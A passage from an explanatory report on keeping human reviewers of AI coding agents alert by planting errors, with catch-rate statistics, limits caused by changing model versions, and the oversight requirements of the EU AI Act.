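The signal detection formula used earlier for airport screeners gives a rough estimate of the effect of planting errors. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5, who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, would catch only about 2% of errors at the natural rate. With planted errors, the same reviewer would catch about 38% and raise one false alarm every two days. In a year of 250 working days with ten real errors, the reviewer might catch about four of them instead of none. The improvement would come entirely from a looser criterion,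 and it would extend to real errors only if they resembled the planted ones.

Planting errors also provides an estimate of how often the reviewer catches them. After 15 working days, the reviewer will have reviewed work containing 60 planted errors. If they caught 48, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 90%.

| Planted errors | Working days for one reviewer | Margin around an 80% catch rate |
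|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 4 | ±20 points |
| 60 | 15 | ±10 points |
| 240 | 60 | ±5 points |

Collecting 60 real errors would take 1,500 working days, or about six years, and the employer would still not know about errors that everybody had missed. A score from planted errors is therefore far better than one from the reviewer's ordinary work, but it applies only to the kinds of error planted. If the 60 are divided equally among four kinds, with 15 of each, the margin of error for any one kind is 20 percentage points.

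These margins also limit what an employer can learn about how long the effects of training last. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from catching 80% of errors to catching 70%, the employer needs about 290 planted errors before the gap and another 290 after it. One reviewer would take more than 14 weeks to see 290, and their performance might change again in that time. Ten reviewers would see that many in about eight working days, but the result would be an average for the team.

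The software must prevent planted actions from taking effect. If the reviewer approves a false payment, the program should cancel it and notify the reviewer that it was a test. Planting bugs in code requires even more care, because any bug that someone forgets to remove stays in the code as a real defect. Employers should also count false alarms, for the same reason as with test drivers.

### Where the comparison with a flight simulator breaks down

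Flight simulators can reproduce an engine fire because engineers understand how engines fail, and a pilot who practises for one in January will find the same aircraft and switches in October. The ways AI agents fail are less well understood, and an agent is less likely to stay the same between practice and a real failure.

During the 28 months that He and colleagues studied, the company's developers adopted the AI coding tool Cursor and then replaced it with Claude Code. Three new versions of the AI model behind Claude Code came out between September 2025 and February 2026. A two-year refresher cycle, like that of nuclear operators, would have spanned all of these changes. A trainer who had collected examples of typical errors at the beginning would have ended up preparing developers to supervise a system they no longer used.

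Newer models may also fail in less obvious ways. While a weak model might call a function that does not exist and immediately crash the program, a stronger one might write a program that runs and passes its tests but applies a discount twice to a few customers. If reviewers learn only the failures they have practised, as the Berlin students did, experience with the first kind of error would do little to prepare them for the second. Teaching reviewers what normal output looks like, which helped people searching luggage, is also harder when normal output changes with each model.

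Reviewers who know that an update may have brought new weaknesses might check the agent more carefully for a while. In the engine-monitoring experiments, people watched the automation better when its reliability varied. But the reliability changed every ten minutes, and nobody knows whether a change every few months would have any such effect.

Planted errors are much easier to update than a flight simulator. Employers can take mistakes found in last month's work and insert similar ones this month, without first building a model of the agent. They can then use the scores to see whether reviewers are keeping up as the agent changes. This makes planted errors more suitable for AI agents than a fixed training course.

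The collection is less helpful for unknown failures, because it can include only errors that somebody has found. Aviation trainers who rely on incident reports have the same problem. An employer could ask a second team to search a random sample of approved actions for errors that reviewers missed. In the earlier example, however, the team would have to examine 5,000 actions, or 25 days of the reviewer's work, to find about one real error, even if the reviewer had caught none. Another AI model could write new errors with less work, but they might share features that real errors lack, and reviewers could learn to spot those features instead.

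Reviewers also miss some errors because they lack the ability to detect them, and planting such errors more often will not help. An employer can check for this by giving reviewers a few actions, telling them that one is wrong, and allowing as much time as they want. If a reviewer who catches half of the planted errors in live work finds nearly all of them in this test, the problem is attention or expectation, and planting errors may help. If the reviewer still finds only half, they need more knowledge or a better way of checking.

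Unaided work can supply some of that knowledge. The programmers who learned Trio without AI became better at debugging programs that use it. But people who practise unaided mostly meet problems they can solve, so they learn to recognise mistakes at that level. If an agent designs a database that its reviewer could not have designed, writing simpler programs one afternoon a week may maintain the reviewer's skills without enabling them to judge the design.

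Checking work is sometimes easier than doing it, so people might be trained to check work they cannot do themselves. Someone who cannot find the two factors of a large number can still multiply two proposed factors to see whether they are right. Similarly, a reviewer who could not write a billing program may be able to test whether it charges customers the correct amount. For such work, teaching people to test an agent's output might work better than having them do the agent's job by hand, though no one appears to have compared the two.

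### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

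Neither article sets a refresher interval or requires anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. The Berlin and Volvo experiments suggest that it would not be enough for an organisation to respond to the requirement about automation bias by telling staff that the bias exists. A record of planted errors caught and missed would be better evidence that an overseer can detect anomalies, and neither article prevents an organisation from keeping one.

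These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them shortly before then (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

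Even then, Article 14 will not directly cover most of the people described here. The Act leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval law and does not list writing ordinary software as a high-risk use. Unlike someone who oversees an AI system for sorting job applications, a programmer who reviews an agent's changes to a shopping website will have no legal right to training in how to catch the agent's mistakes.
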